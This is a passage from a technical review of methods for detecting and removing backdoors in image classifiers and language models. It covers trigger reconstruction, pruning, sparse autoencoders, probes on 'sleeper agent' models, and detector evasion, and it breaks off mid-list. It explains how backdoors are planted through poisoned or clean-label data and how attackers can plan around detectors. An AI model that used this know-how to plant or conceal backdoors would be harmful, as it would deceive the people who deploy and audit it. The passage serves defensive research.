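For example, the patterns for ten classes might cover 20, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90 pixels. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 7.5. The smallest pattern has an index of 53.5 / 11.1 = 4.8, while the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The detector would report a backdoor that targets the first class.

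Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models and their healthy counterparts. The index was above 3 in every poisoned model and below 2 in every healthy one. Two of the poisoned models came from the same healthy network, so the test included only five healthy models. Five is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of healthy models would still clear all five about one time in 20.

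The threshold of 2 also does not account for the number of classes. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, at least one class would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean in about 21% of healthy models with ten classes, and in 63% of those with 43. In a poisoned model that recognised 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class but also 23 healthy ones. The test that Li and colleagues designed for spiking networks corrects for the number of classes.

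The search covers every class, so it takes longer for models with more classes. It took 14.6 seconds per class for that model, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and completing only the most suspicious ones and a random sample for comparison. For the largest models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues then use the reconstructed trigger to rank the units in the second-to-last layer by how much their activation rises when the trigger is added to clean images. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% of units had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the real one. The attack still worked when the researchers switched off every other unit in the layer. Wang and colleagues decide whether the model is poisoned before they rank the units, and the decision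 does not depend on the ranking.

The method fails on large triggers because it looks for small ones. When Liu and colleagues compared it with their own detector on CIFAR-10 networks, it found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with a 6% trigger, and none with a larger trigger. The method also needs plenty of data. In another CIFAR-10 test with 6% triggers, its detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

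### Searching along critical paths

*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses critical paths to avoid depending on the size of the trigger. The earlier path methods compared individual inputs, whereas CatchBackdoor changes inputs until their paths lead to a suspected backdoor. This resembles fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until something goes wrong.

A unit's contribution here is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's average activation. The gradient shortcut from earlier sections multiplies this derivative by the activation, which gives a dormant unit a score of zero. Without that multiplication, a dormant unit can rank first. On the clean image in the toy classifier, the derivative is 0.95 for the dormant unit h2, 0.24 for h1 and −0.36 for h3. But the rescaling trick from earlier sections still hides h2 by lowering its derivative to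 0.12, below that of h1.

The search has five steps:

1. Start from a clean image or random noise, and form a path from the three units with the largest contributions in each layer.
2. Repeatedly increase the contributions of the units on the path and calculate the path again.
3. After about 30 rounds, keep the units that appeared most often in each layer.
4. Use the gradient of this final path with respect to the input to make a pattern, and add it to the starting image at half strength.
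5. Do this for many starting images, and flag the model if more than half of the altered images receive the same label.

In a poisoned model, searches that start from different images should end on the same path, the one the backdoor uses. In small poisoned networks for handwritten digits, the overlap between the path found by the search and the path of real triggered images settled at about 0.6 after 35 rounds. Overlap is the number of units in both paths divided by the number in either, so at 0.6, two paths of equal length share about three-quarters of their units. Starting from random noise worked about as well as starting from clean images.

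Jin and colleagues tested the 50% threshold on 50 healthy and 50 poisoned models, and report that the healthy ones fell below it. They also report an AUC usually above 0.9 for thresholds between 40% and 60%. An AUC normally covers all thresholds, so reporting one for each threshold is unusual. If they calculated each AUC from yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold, it equals the average of the share of poisoned models detected and the share of healthy models passed. An AUC of 0.9 could then mean that the test caught every poisoned model but wrongly flagged a fifth of the healthy ones.

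The main comparison with other detectors covers 11 attacks but only poisoned models, so it does not measure false alarms. It reports the share of altered images that changed to the target label, averaged over models. This share was usually around 90% for BadNets, but between 55% and 61% for DFST, which hides its trigger in the image's style. Because the DFST averages are so close to the threshold, some individual models may have fallen below it.

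CatchBackdoor was much less sensitive to trigger size than Neural Cleanse. On a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger measured 10 by 10 pixels. CatchBackdoor still changed 70% of labels when the trigger measured 22 by 22, almost half of the image. CatchBackdoor failed on Marksman, an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class. Jin and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor creates several paths, so the searches end on different ones.

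They also trained models to evade the detector, either by evening out the contributions of units in one layer or by making the units' contributions for triggered images resemble those for clean images. At least 85% of labels still changed. Producing 100 altered images took 172 seconds for the smallest network and 940 seconds for VGG-19. On VGG-19, Neural Cleanse took 1,907 seconds and Artificial Brain Stimulation took 864.

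### Adding noise to every unit

Wu and Wang used harmful changes to a network's weights to choose which units to prune. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of changes to judge the whole model. Its detector perturbs every unit at once to raise the error on clean images as much as possible, with a budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. It relies on Wu and Wang's observation that a poisoned model's mistakes collect in the target class. The same budget would separate the two versions of the toy classifier, since it is large enough to activate the backdoor but too small to cause errors in the version without h2.

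Real networks gave inconsistent results from one run to the next, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the random start of the search. To make the difference clearer, they learn a mask m for the features z that enter the final classification layer. The mask minimises

L(m · z) − L((1 − m) · z) + λ · Σ m

where L is the classification error. The first two terms keep the features that support correct answers inside the mask and leave out those that lead to mistakes. The last term keeps the mask small. The detector then applies the inverse mask, 1 − m, to the perturbed network and flags the model if most of its predictions fall in one class. In their tests, the inverse mask hardly affected the accuracy of healthy networks under noise but greatly reduced that of poisoned ones.

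The result depends on λ. On a CIFAR-10 model, the mask kept 96% of its maximum size when λ was 0.7 but only 7% when λ was 0.8. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.75. A defender can choose λ by watching the mask's size, without knowing whether the model is poisoned.

The tests covered 60 healthy and 300 poisoned CIFAR-10 models, with three network designs and five attacks. The table totals the results for BAN and four other detectors. Three of the detectors, FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF, reconstruct a trigger using the network's internal features instead of only the image's pixels.

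| Detector | Poisoned models detected, of 300 | Healthy models flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 |
| Unicorn | 243 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, improved version | 260 | 9 |
| BAN | 290 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse detected 56 of the 60 models poisoned with BadNets but none of the 60 poisoned with the input-aware attack, which uses a different trigger for each image. With its default settings, Unicorn classified every model as poisoned, including the healthy ones, so Xu and colleagues changed the settings before the comparison.

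According to the abstract, BAN improves detection success by an average of 9.99% over BTI-DBF, the previous best method. In the totals above, the gain is 10.0 percentage points on the poisoned models and 10.8 when healthy models are included. Xu and colleagues compared BAN with their own improved version of BTI-DBF. The original does not penalize the size of the mask, so the mask can grow to include all the features and leave none for the backdoor. On ResNet-18, the original detected 51 of 100 poisoned models, the improved version detected 96, and BAN detected 98.

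BAN is also faster than BTI-DBF because it does not search each class separately. It took 56 seconds for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it took 19 minutes instead of 97. Across this subset and Tiny-ImageNet, BAN detected all 40 poisoned models and passed all 20 healthy ones.

The detector needs clean images amounting to 1% of the training set. It can identify the target class but not individual units, because it perturbs all the units together. It uses their combined response, so a backdoor doesn't have to depend on a single neuron to be detected.

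### Strong paths in an intrusion detector

A company that trains its own model on outside data may have examples of the trigger among that data without knowing which they are. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied this situation in a network that classifies records of computer traffic as harmless or malicious. They had observed that triggers in such data create abnormally strong paths through the network.

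An active path is a chain of weights from an input feature to the output that passes only through units that are switched on. With ReLU units, the output for one record is a linear function of the features, so the contribution of feature j to record i is

φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij is the slope of the output with respect to it. The method calculates these contributions for all records and groups records with similar ones. It then compares each group with the largest, which serves as the reference for normal behaviour.

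The researchers planted a trigger in the time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel through a network. The highest value in a normal record was between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1% of the data and labelled the malicious records in that 1% as harmless. The method found two groups among the records that the neural network classified as harmless. The groups differed mainly in the time-to-live feature, and the smaller one contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66.

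To remove the backdoor, they deleted weights from that feature to the first hidden layer if the suspicious group used them often. Before the repair, the network correctly classified only 5.2% of malicious records that contained the trigger. Afterwards, it classified 90.9% correctly, about the same as for malicious records without the trigger. A second backdoor, which used two features, gave similar results, but the contributions stood out less.

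Høyheim and colleagues caution that the evidence comes from one synthetic dataset and that they planted the backdoors themselves. They tested two poisoned networks and no healthy ones, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or an ordinary correlation between features. An analyst has to decide whether there is a legitimate reason for the network to rely so heavily on one feature.

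### Natural triggers

Healthy models can contain features that act like triggers, and these features are a major cause of false alarms. For example, a network may learn to treat antlers as such strong evidence of a deer that adding them to any picture makes the network classify it as a deer. Jin and colleagues call a pattern a natural backdoor if it has a similar effect to a trigger but nobody planted it.

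Liu and colleagues found this problem when they ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network poisoned with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. Depending on the random start, the method produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern that probably represented a wing the other 40%. For the healthy class "deer", it produced a pattern resembling an antler. Natural features can therefore hide a real trigger or cause a false alarm.

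The difficulty remains when we look inside the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a healthy neuron can raise one class sharply if it represents a strong and unique feature. Their search for an input pattern should rule out most of these neurons, but it would still flag a small natural feature that raises that class on every image. Such a feature would be a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with the model.

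One possible solution is to compare the suspected trigger with the natural features of the classes. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* proposes doing this with symmetric feature differencing, which is aimed at complex triggers.

### How many flagged models are poisoned?

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 models are poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. It would flag 90 poisoned models and 990 healthy ones.

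| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models are poisoned, or about 8%. A flagged model is about eight times as likely to be poisoned as a model picked at random, but it is still probably healthy. Only about 0.1% of the models that pass the test are poisoned.

The general formula for the share of flagged models that are poisoned is

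d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of all models that are poisoned. If half of the models were poisoned, as in the TrojAI collection, 90% of the flagged ones would be poisoned. The detector is the same in both cases, so its success on a balanced test set can give a buyer too much confidence in an alarm.

BAN raised no false alarms on 60 healthy CIFAR-10 models, which looks much better, but 60 models are too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 4.9% would raise no false alarms on 60 healthy models about one time in 20. At that rate, and with 1% of models poisoned, only about one in six flagged models would be poisoned. A tester would need about 300 healthy models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only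 to healthy models like those in the test.

False alarms also do harm if the buyer repairs every flagged model, because repair can reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues repair models by fine-tuning them under the same kind of noise. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 99.3% to 2.2% and clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 3 to 8.5 points, depending on the attack. Those models were poisoned, but a healthy one could lose accuracy in the same way.

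Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 45% of the models flagged by both detectors would be poisoned, compared with 8% of those flagged by one. But a natural trigger could cause both to flag a model that nobody poisoned. When Jin and colleagues scanned 200 downloaded models that estimate a person's age or gender, CatchBackdoor, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation all gave high scores to the same three models. All three detectors search for patterns that push images into one class, so their agreement is good evidence that such patterns exist in those models, but weak evidence that someone put them there.

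## Do the measures work on language models?

Most of the detectors in the previous section rely on a short list of classes, which a large language model doesn't have. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adding it to the text. Researchers have traced several backdoors to small parts of language models, but nearly always by using the trigger. Without it, the older measures have done poorly. For example, Fine-Pruning found almost none of the planted neurons in ChatGLM.

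### What changes

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to this list, then a block of neurons called the MLP processes each token separately and adds its output. Researchers score both heads and neurons.

Neural Cleanse tests every class as a possible target, but a defender can't test every possible output when the output is a sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token answers. It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If a backdoor makes a model refuse requests, a test that looks for one exact sentence will miss a reworded refusal and wrongly indicate that the backdoor is gone.

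In a language model, a trigger can be a topic, a date or a style of writing instead of a fixed pattern. This undermines dormancy tests, because a defender's ordinary text may happen to contain the topic. Reconstructing a trigger is also harder than it is for images, because an optimiser has to swap whole tokens instead of adjusting pixels gradually.

Outliers are less informative in language models, which have many more units and contain a few extremely critical neurons even when healthy. The calculation that gave about six chance outliers in ResNet-18 gives about 1.5 million in Qwen2.5-72B. Each neuron also has a separate activation for every token, so averaging over tokens can hide a brief response. An activation of 20 on one token in a 200-token prompt raises the neuron's average by only 0.1.

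A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, which breaks the assumption that backdoor units do little besides respond to the trigger. If a backdoor neuron is also active on ordinary text, a dormancy test will miss it, and removing it may damage the model's normal abilities.

### Explaining a known backdoor

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model refuse any request that began with a nonsense phrase. Another made it comply with harmful requests that contained "cf". The third made it misclassify news written in the style of poetry, so its trigger had no fixed words.

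The method learns two masks over the model's neurons, much like the invertible masks described earlier. One mask has to preserve normal answers on both clean and triggered inputs. The other has to produce the backdoor response, but only on triggered inputs. Learning the masks requires having the trigger, because the program adds it to 100 training examples. "Neurons" here also include the outputs of weight matrices inside attention heads.

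The table shows the results of removing the neurons that the first mask switched off. All figures are percentages. The researchers measured attack success rates on datasets they had not used to plant the backdoors. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
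|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| Llama, poetry | 0.14 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 99.6 | 5.5 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13 | 89.5 | 6.3 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, poetry | 0.08 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 88.9 | 86.5 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 3.3 points. The backdoors therefore depended on a small share of neurons that the models mostly did not need. The poetry backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove.

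Another test shows why a repair should also be judged by the model's ordinary ability. The program rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 when it runs the model, but adjusts the unrounded value during training. When Yu and colleagues left out this step, the attack success rate and the mathematics score both fell to zero, so the attack failed only because the model no longer worked.

The paper concludes that the backdoor is in a compact, specialised part of the network, separate from normal abilities. Its figures for the second mask do not fully support this. In Llama, that mask kept about 1.7% of the neurons, which were enough to reproduce the refusal backdoor every time. The neurons that both masks kept also made up 1.70% of the network. Taken literally, these figures mean that the cleaned model contained nearly all the neurons in the backdoor's circuit and lacked only a few that the backdoor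 needed.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the backdoor in the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had also poisoned by fine-tuning. They recorded each head's average activation on triggered inputs, then inserted these averages one head at a time while the model processed clean inputs. They measured how far each insertion shifted the model towards the backdoor response.

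In their main result, ablating about 3% of the heads, or roughly 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, reduced attack success by over 90%. The effect was much weaker for some backdoors, and this figure does not measure the effect on the model's ordinary ability. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports large effects from single heads. Its experiments made one head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes the head's learned attention pattern. In the layers that mattered most, this lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

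Backdoors can also show up in how attention heads behave. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that the triggers it tested gave certain heads highly consistent attention patterns in several models. The trigger produces these patterns, so a defender with only clean text might not see them.

### Heads that already have a job

A backdoor that enters a model during its original training may rely on existing units. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors in the original training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

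Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They scored each head by activation patching, which means copying its activation from one run of the model into another:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the head's activation from the real trigger) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one. They scored the heads again without any trigger, comparing text in French or German with English text, to find those that normally encode the output language.

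The two lists of top ten heads shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. By chance, they would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses the model's existing language components instead of a separate circuit. They warn that defences which look for anomalous activations may miss such triggers.

Ablating the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German harder to predict than ablating random heads did, so removing the backdoor this way would harm the model's German. In the two larger models, ablation had no significant effect on French, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. A high patching score therefore does not guarantee that removing the head will stop the behaviour.

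*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the French backdoor's signal passes through a single token position, the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the residual stream at that position, at any layer, stopped the language switch. A backdoor can therefore depend on one token position without relying on a dedicated neuron.

The overlap with normal functions is a greater concern when those functions protect users. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a backdoor as a single direction in a model's activations, meaning a pattern of change across many neurons. This direction correlates with the directions that control refusals, so removing it also makes the model less safe. The proposed repair preserves the part of the backdoor direction that overlaps with refusals, but it requires information about the trigger.

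### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

If neurons have mixed roles, a possible solution is to replace them with better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ h_j · d_j

where x̂ is the approximation of the activations, b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j and h_j is its strength, which is zero for most features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. Ablating a feature means leaving its term out of the sum.

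In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests, and scored them by F1. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that activate a feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

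To test whether a feature also controlled the response, the researchers removed it from triggered prompts and added it to clean ones. An autoencoder only approximates the activations, so inserting it can break the backdoor even with no feature ablated. They therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the autoencoder in place and all its features intact.

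The features that best detected a trigger often had no effect on the behaviour. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, one attention feature detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but ablating the features selected from the same autoencoder did not reduce the switch to French. In the residual stream of the same layer, ablating a selected set of features reduced the share of triggered prompts that caused the switch from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

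For German, ablation at this layer reduced the rate of switching from 92% to zero, but adding the features to clean prompts had almost no effect. The state that triggers German may require several features together, or the model may be weaker in German, which made up less than 1% of its training data. In the last layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations occurred on those prompts. It mainly indicated that the model was about to write French, and ablation there did not stop the switch.

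This distinction also applies to neurons. A unit that responds only to the trigger is good evidence for an investigator, but it may be the wrong one to prune. These tests measured changes in the output language, so they do not show how the ablations affected the model's other abilities.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows it. Ablating selected features in a later layer reduced the French switch from 75% to 39% and the German switch from 92% to 39%. But they still compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones in their analysis, and they acknowledge that identifying the route from trigger to behaviour requires examples of the trigger.

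### Searching without the trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests under conditions closer to those a defender faces. The tests covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Each contained a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. Two of the attacks used fine-tuning or similar training, and two edited the weights directly.

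The defence first searches for a substitute trigger. It places three tokens in front of harmful requests and repeatedly swaps them to make the model respond more as it does to harmless requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the substitute. A neuron is suspicious if its activation is positive in both cases and the substitute raises it by more than η in absolute terms and by more than a fraction λ in relative terms. In most parts of the MLP, a neuron is also suspicious if its activation changes sign and the change is larger than η.

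With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the rule would treat four neurons as follows:

| Normal activation | With the substitute trigger | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.5 | Yes, up by 1.5 and by 75% |
| 10.0 | 11.5 | No, up by only 15% |
| −0.8 | 0.6 | Yes, it changes sign by 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | No, up by only 0.5 |

The defence shrinks the weights of the selected neurons, on average 0.1% of the model's neurons. In the five smaller models, this reduced mean attack success from 65.18% to 2.90% for the substitute triggers and 2.52% for the original ones. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance on tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions. Two older pruning defences, designed mainly for models that classify text, left mean attack success at 31.83% and 31.09%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning left it at 22.61%, but three of the models ended at only 1% to 3%, so locating neurons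 was evidently unnecessary for those three.

The search kept a substitute trigger only if its success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's, but a defender without the original trigger could not know its success rate. Li and colleagues also chose η and λ for each model to keep the number of selected neurons reasonable.

A substitute trigger is also weak evidence that a model is poisoned. Most of those found were meaningless strings unrelated to the original triggers. The search is based on GCG, a method for finding strings that make unpoisoned models comply with harmful requests, so it might find similar strings for an unpoisoned model too, much as image attacks find adversarial examples. Li and colleagues report results only for backdoored models, so their experiments support a method of repair but don't show that it can detect poisoned models or neurons.

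Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner classifies whole models by looking for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

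Dormancy still deserves attention in language models because dormant neurons can carry a backdoor in AI agents, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) show in *Lazarus, veni foras*. However, audits of the weights alone flagged 91.4% of the altered test models, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. For backdoors from poisoned training data, no published test appears to show that scores for individual neurons can separate poisoned language models from healthy ones when the trigger is unknown. Sparse features have also had little such testing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares several types of autoencoder, notes that nobody had previously evaluated them systematically for backdoor detection.

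### Reading many neurons at once

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of many activations, so there is no need to choose a single unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that a team including MacDiarmid had deliberately given backdoors. One of these models behaved normally when the year in the prompt was 2023 but harmfully when it was 2024.

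To build a probe without the trigger, the researchers used pairs of generic prompts that differed in their answer, such as a question about dangerous behaviour answered "yes" or "no". They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other, which gave a direction u. The score for a new input is

score = u · h(x)

where h(x) is the residual stream at the last token. The probes reached an AUC above 0.99 at recognising when the model was about to misbehave, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, even though the prompt pairs contained no information about the trigger.

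A direction in activation space can reveal a backdoor that no single neuron shows clearly. Suppose a trigger raises each of 100 neurons by half a standard deviation, and the neurons otherwise vary independently. One neuron alone would separate triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of only 0.64. The sum of all 100, which is one such direction, rises by 50 times a single neuron's standard deviation, while its own standard deviation is 10 times a single neuron's. The sum therefore shifts by five of its own standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.9998.

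The success of the probes suggests that directions are often better to inspect than neurons, although some individual neurons may carry the signal too. A probe can protect a model in use because it flags an input when the backdoor is about to act. But a buyer or auditor who has only clean prompts can't use it to find out whether a model has a backdoor, because those prompts leave the backdoor inactive.

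Probes trained on examples of the trigger provide weaker evidence. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish triggered from clean inputs and reached 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. That early, a classifier may just be recognising the trigger's words, which it could also do in a healthy model. The probes in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also learned from labelled clean and triggered inputs.

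The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to probe. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a simple switch, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, naturally creates two groups of activations that a straight boundary can separate. Deceptive behaviour that developed gradually, without a planted trigger, might not produce such clearly separated groups.

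## When is there no distinct unit to find?

The search for backdoor units rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The backdoor depends on few units.
2. Those units do little else.
3. A measure that the defender can calculate separates them from the rest.
4. Healthy units rarely look the same.

If all four premises are true, a defender can find the units, remove them and keep a working network. Any one premise can fail while the others hold. In the BDefects4NN models, for example, localisation scores generally fell as the planted backdoors grew, even though the planted units carried the attack.

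### Backdoors in units that also do normal work

In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. If a stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit", the network has to learn to override its evidence for a stop sign whenever the sticker appears. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. The units that recognise the target class already support the right answer on these images, so the network has nothing to override. Training may then connect the trigger to those units instead of building a separate route.

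The toy classifier can show the consequence. Suppose it has no h2, and the trigger instead raises h1, the unit that recognises the target class, by 2. A clean image of the other class has h1 = 0.5 and h3 = 1, as before. A genuine image of the target class has h1 = 2 and h3 = 0.5. The table gives the target logit first.

| Image | All units working | h1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Other class, clean | 1 against 3, correct | 0 against 3, correct |
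| Other class, with the trigger | 5 against 3, hijacked | 0 against 3, correct |
| Target class, clean | 4 against 1.5, correct | 0 against 1.5, wrong |

Removing h1 stops the attack, but the classifier can no longer recognise the target class. In a network with ten equally common classes, losing one class lowers accuracy by up to ten points. A defender who stops pruning once accuracy has fallen by four points would therefore keep h1. A search for dormant units would also miss h1, because it is active on clean images.

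Riaño and colleagues tested firing-rate pruning on spiking networks against a clean-label timing attack, which alters some recordings of the target class but not their labels or the number of events at each pixel. They pruned the last hidden layer of six kinds of poisoned network. The table shows how many points attack success had fallen by the time pruning reached its limit of four points of lost accuracy, with the standard error over three training runs.

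| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture | 25 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 12 ± 11 | 28 ± 27 |

Pruning had no effect in three cases and lowered attack success by at most 28 points in the others. These reductions varied widely between runs, as the large standard errors show.

Riaño and colleagues explain that the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. This is plausible, but they did not measure which neurons respond to the trigger or, for comparison, prune a network trained on a version of the attack with changed labels. Miah and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning usually failed on spiking networks, so the cause may be the type of network or the ranking by firing rate.

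The experiment also left out fine-tuning, the second half of Fine-Pruning. Riaño and colleagues expect fine-tuning would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. But if the backdoor shares neurons with the network's normal task, fine-tuning on clean data can change those neurons' weights, as Liu and colleagues argued about their own pruning-aware attack.

A backdoor trained with correctly labeled samples does not always share its units with the normal task. In Wu and Wang's tests on image classifiers, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed most of the effect of two clean-label backdoors while largely preserving accuracy. Riaño and colleagues ranked neurons only by firing rate, so a measure of sensitivity might have found units that their ranking missed.

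A backdoor can also leave a trace in a whole layer without depending on units that pruning can isolate. Riaño and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures, a method for finding poisoned examples in the training data. It collects a layer's activations for one class, finds the direction in which they vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along it. In the convolutional network for N-MNIST, it found all the recordings poisoned with the strongest trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though pruning the same layer had not weakened the attack at all. A check ruled out differences in how the researchers had prepared the clean and poisoned recordings as the cause. But the method did not work reliably in the other networks, and it needs the poisoned training data.

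### Measures that an attacker can plan around

Most detectors look for a side effect of a backdoor, such as dormant units or unusually large weights. The attacker only needs the trigger to change the model's answer, which may be possible without the side effect. An attacker can also read about a published detector and run it on the model before release. Tests on attacks that weren't designed to evade a detector therefore probably overestimate how often it would catch an informed attacker.

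Riaño and colleagues built a detector for their own attack that compares the share of a recording's events in each time step with the shares in clean recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught between 93% and 100% of the altered recordings across all triggers and networks. They chose its features knowing what the attack changes, and they caution that it may fail against an attacker who preserves those features.

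Evading a detector can be difficult or have drawbacks for the attacker, as in the evasion tests of the membrane-potential detector and CatchBackdoor. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that most attacks designed to hide in the inputs still leave prominent backdoor units, but that an attack can avoid leaving them.

A 2022 result shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* conjectures that something close to such an undetectable backdoor is possible in ResNets and Vision Transformers, two modern kinds of image classifier.

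These results also limit what unit scores can detect. A score that is quick to compute and differs reliably between backdoored and clean models is itself an efficient test. So if no efficient test can find a backdoor, no such score exists for it, whether based on activations, weights or sensitivity.

### When the original looks just as strange

Healthy networks contain dormant units, extremely critical units and natural triggers, so an unusual unit may have nothing to do with an attacker. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a more basic problem, in which the backdoored function and the original have exactly the same form.

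Some functions output 1 for a single special input and 0 for every other input. If an attacker knows the trigger in advance and can also choose the original function, they can choose one whose special input is the trigger, then move the special input elsewhere. The new function counts as backdoored because it disagrees with the original on the trigger. But it still has exactly one special input, and it treats the trigger like any ordinary input, so a defender who sees only one of the two functions can do no better than guess whether it is backdoored.

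Whether such a function has a backdoor therefore depends on which function it replaced. A defender needs to assume some qualitative difference between the original and the backdoored version.

### When detection is possible in principle

Christiano and colleagues obtain this difference by letting chance pick the trigger after the attacker has chosen the original. They define detection as a game:

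1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
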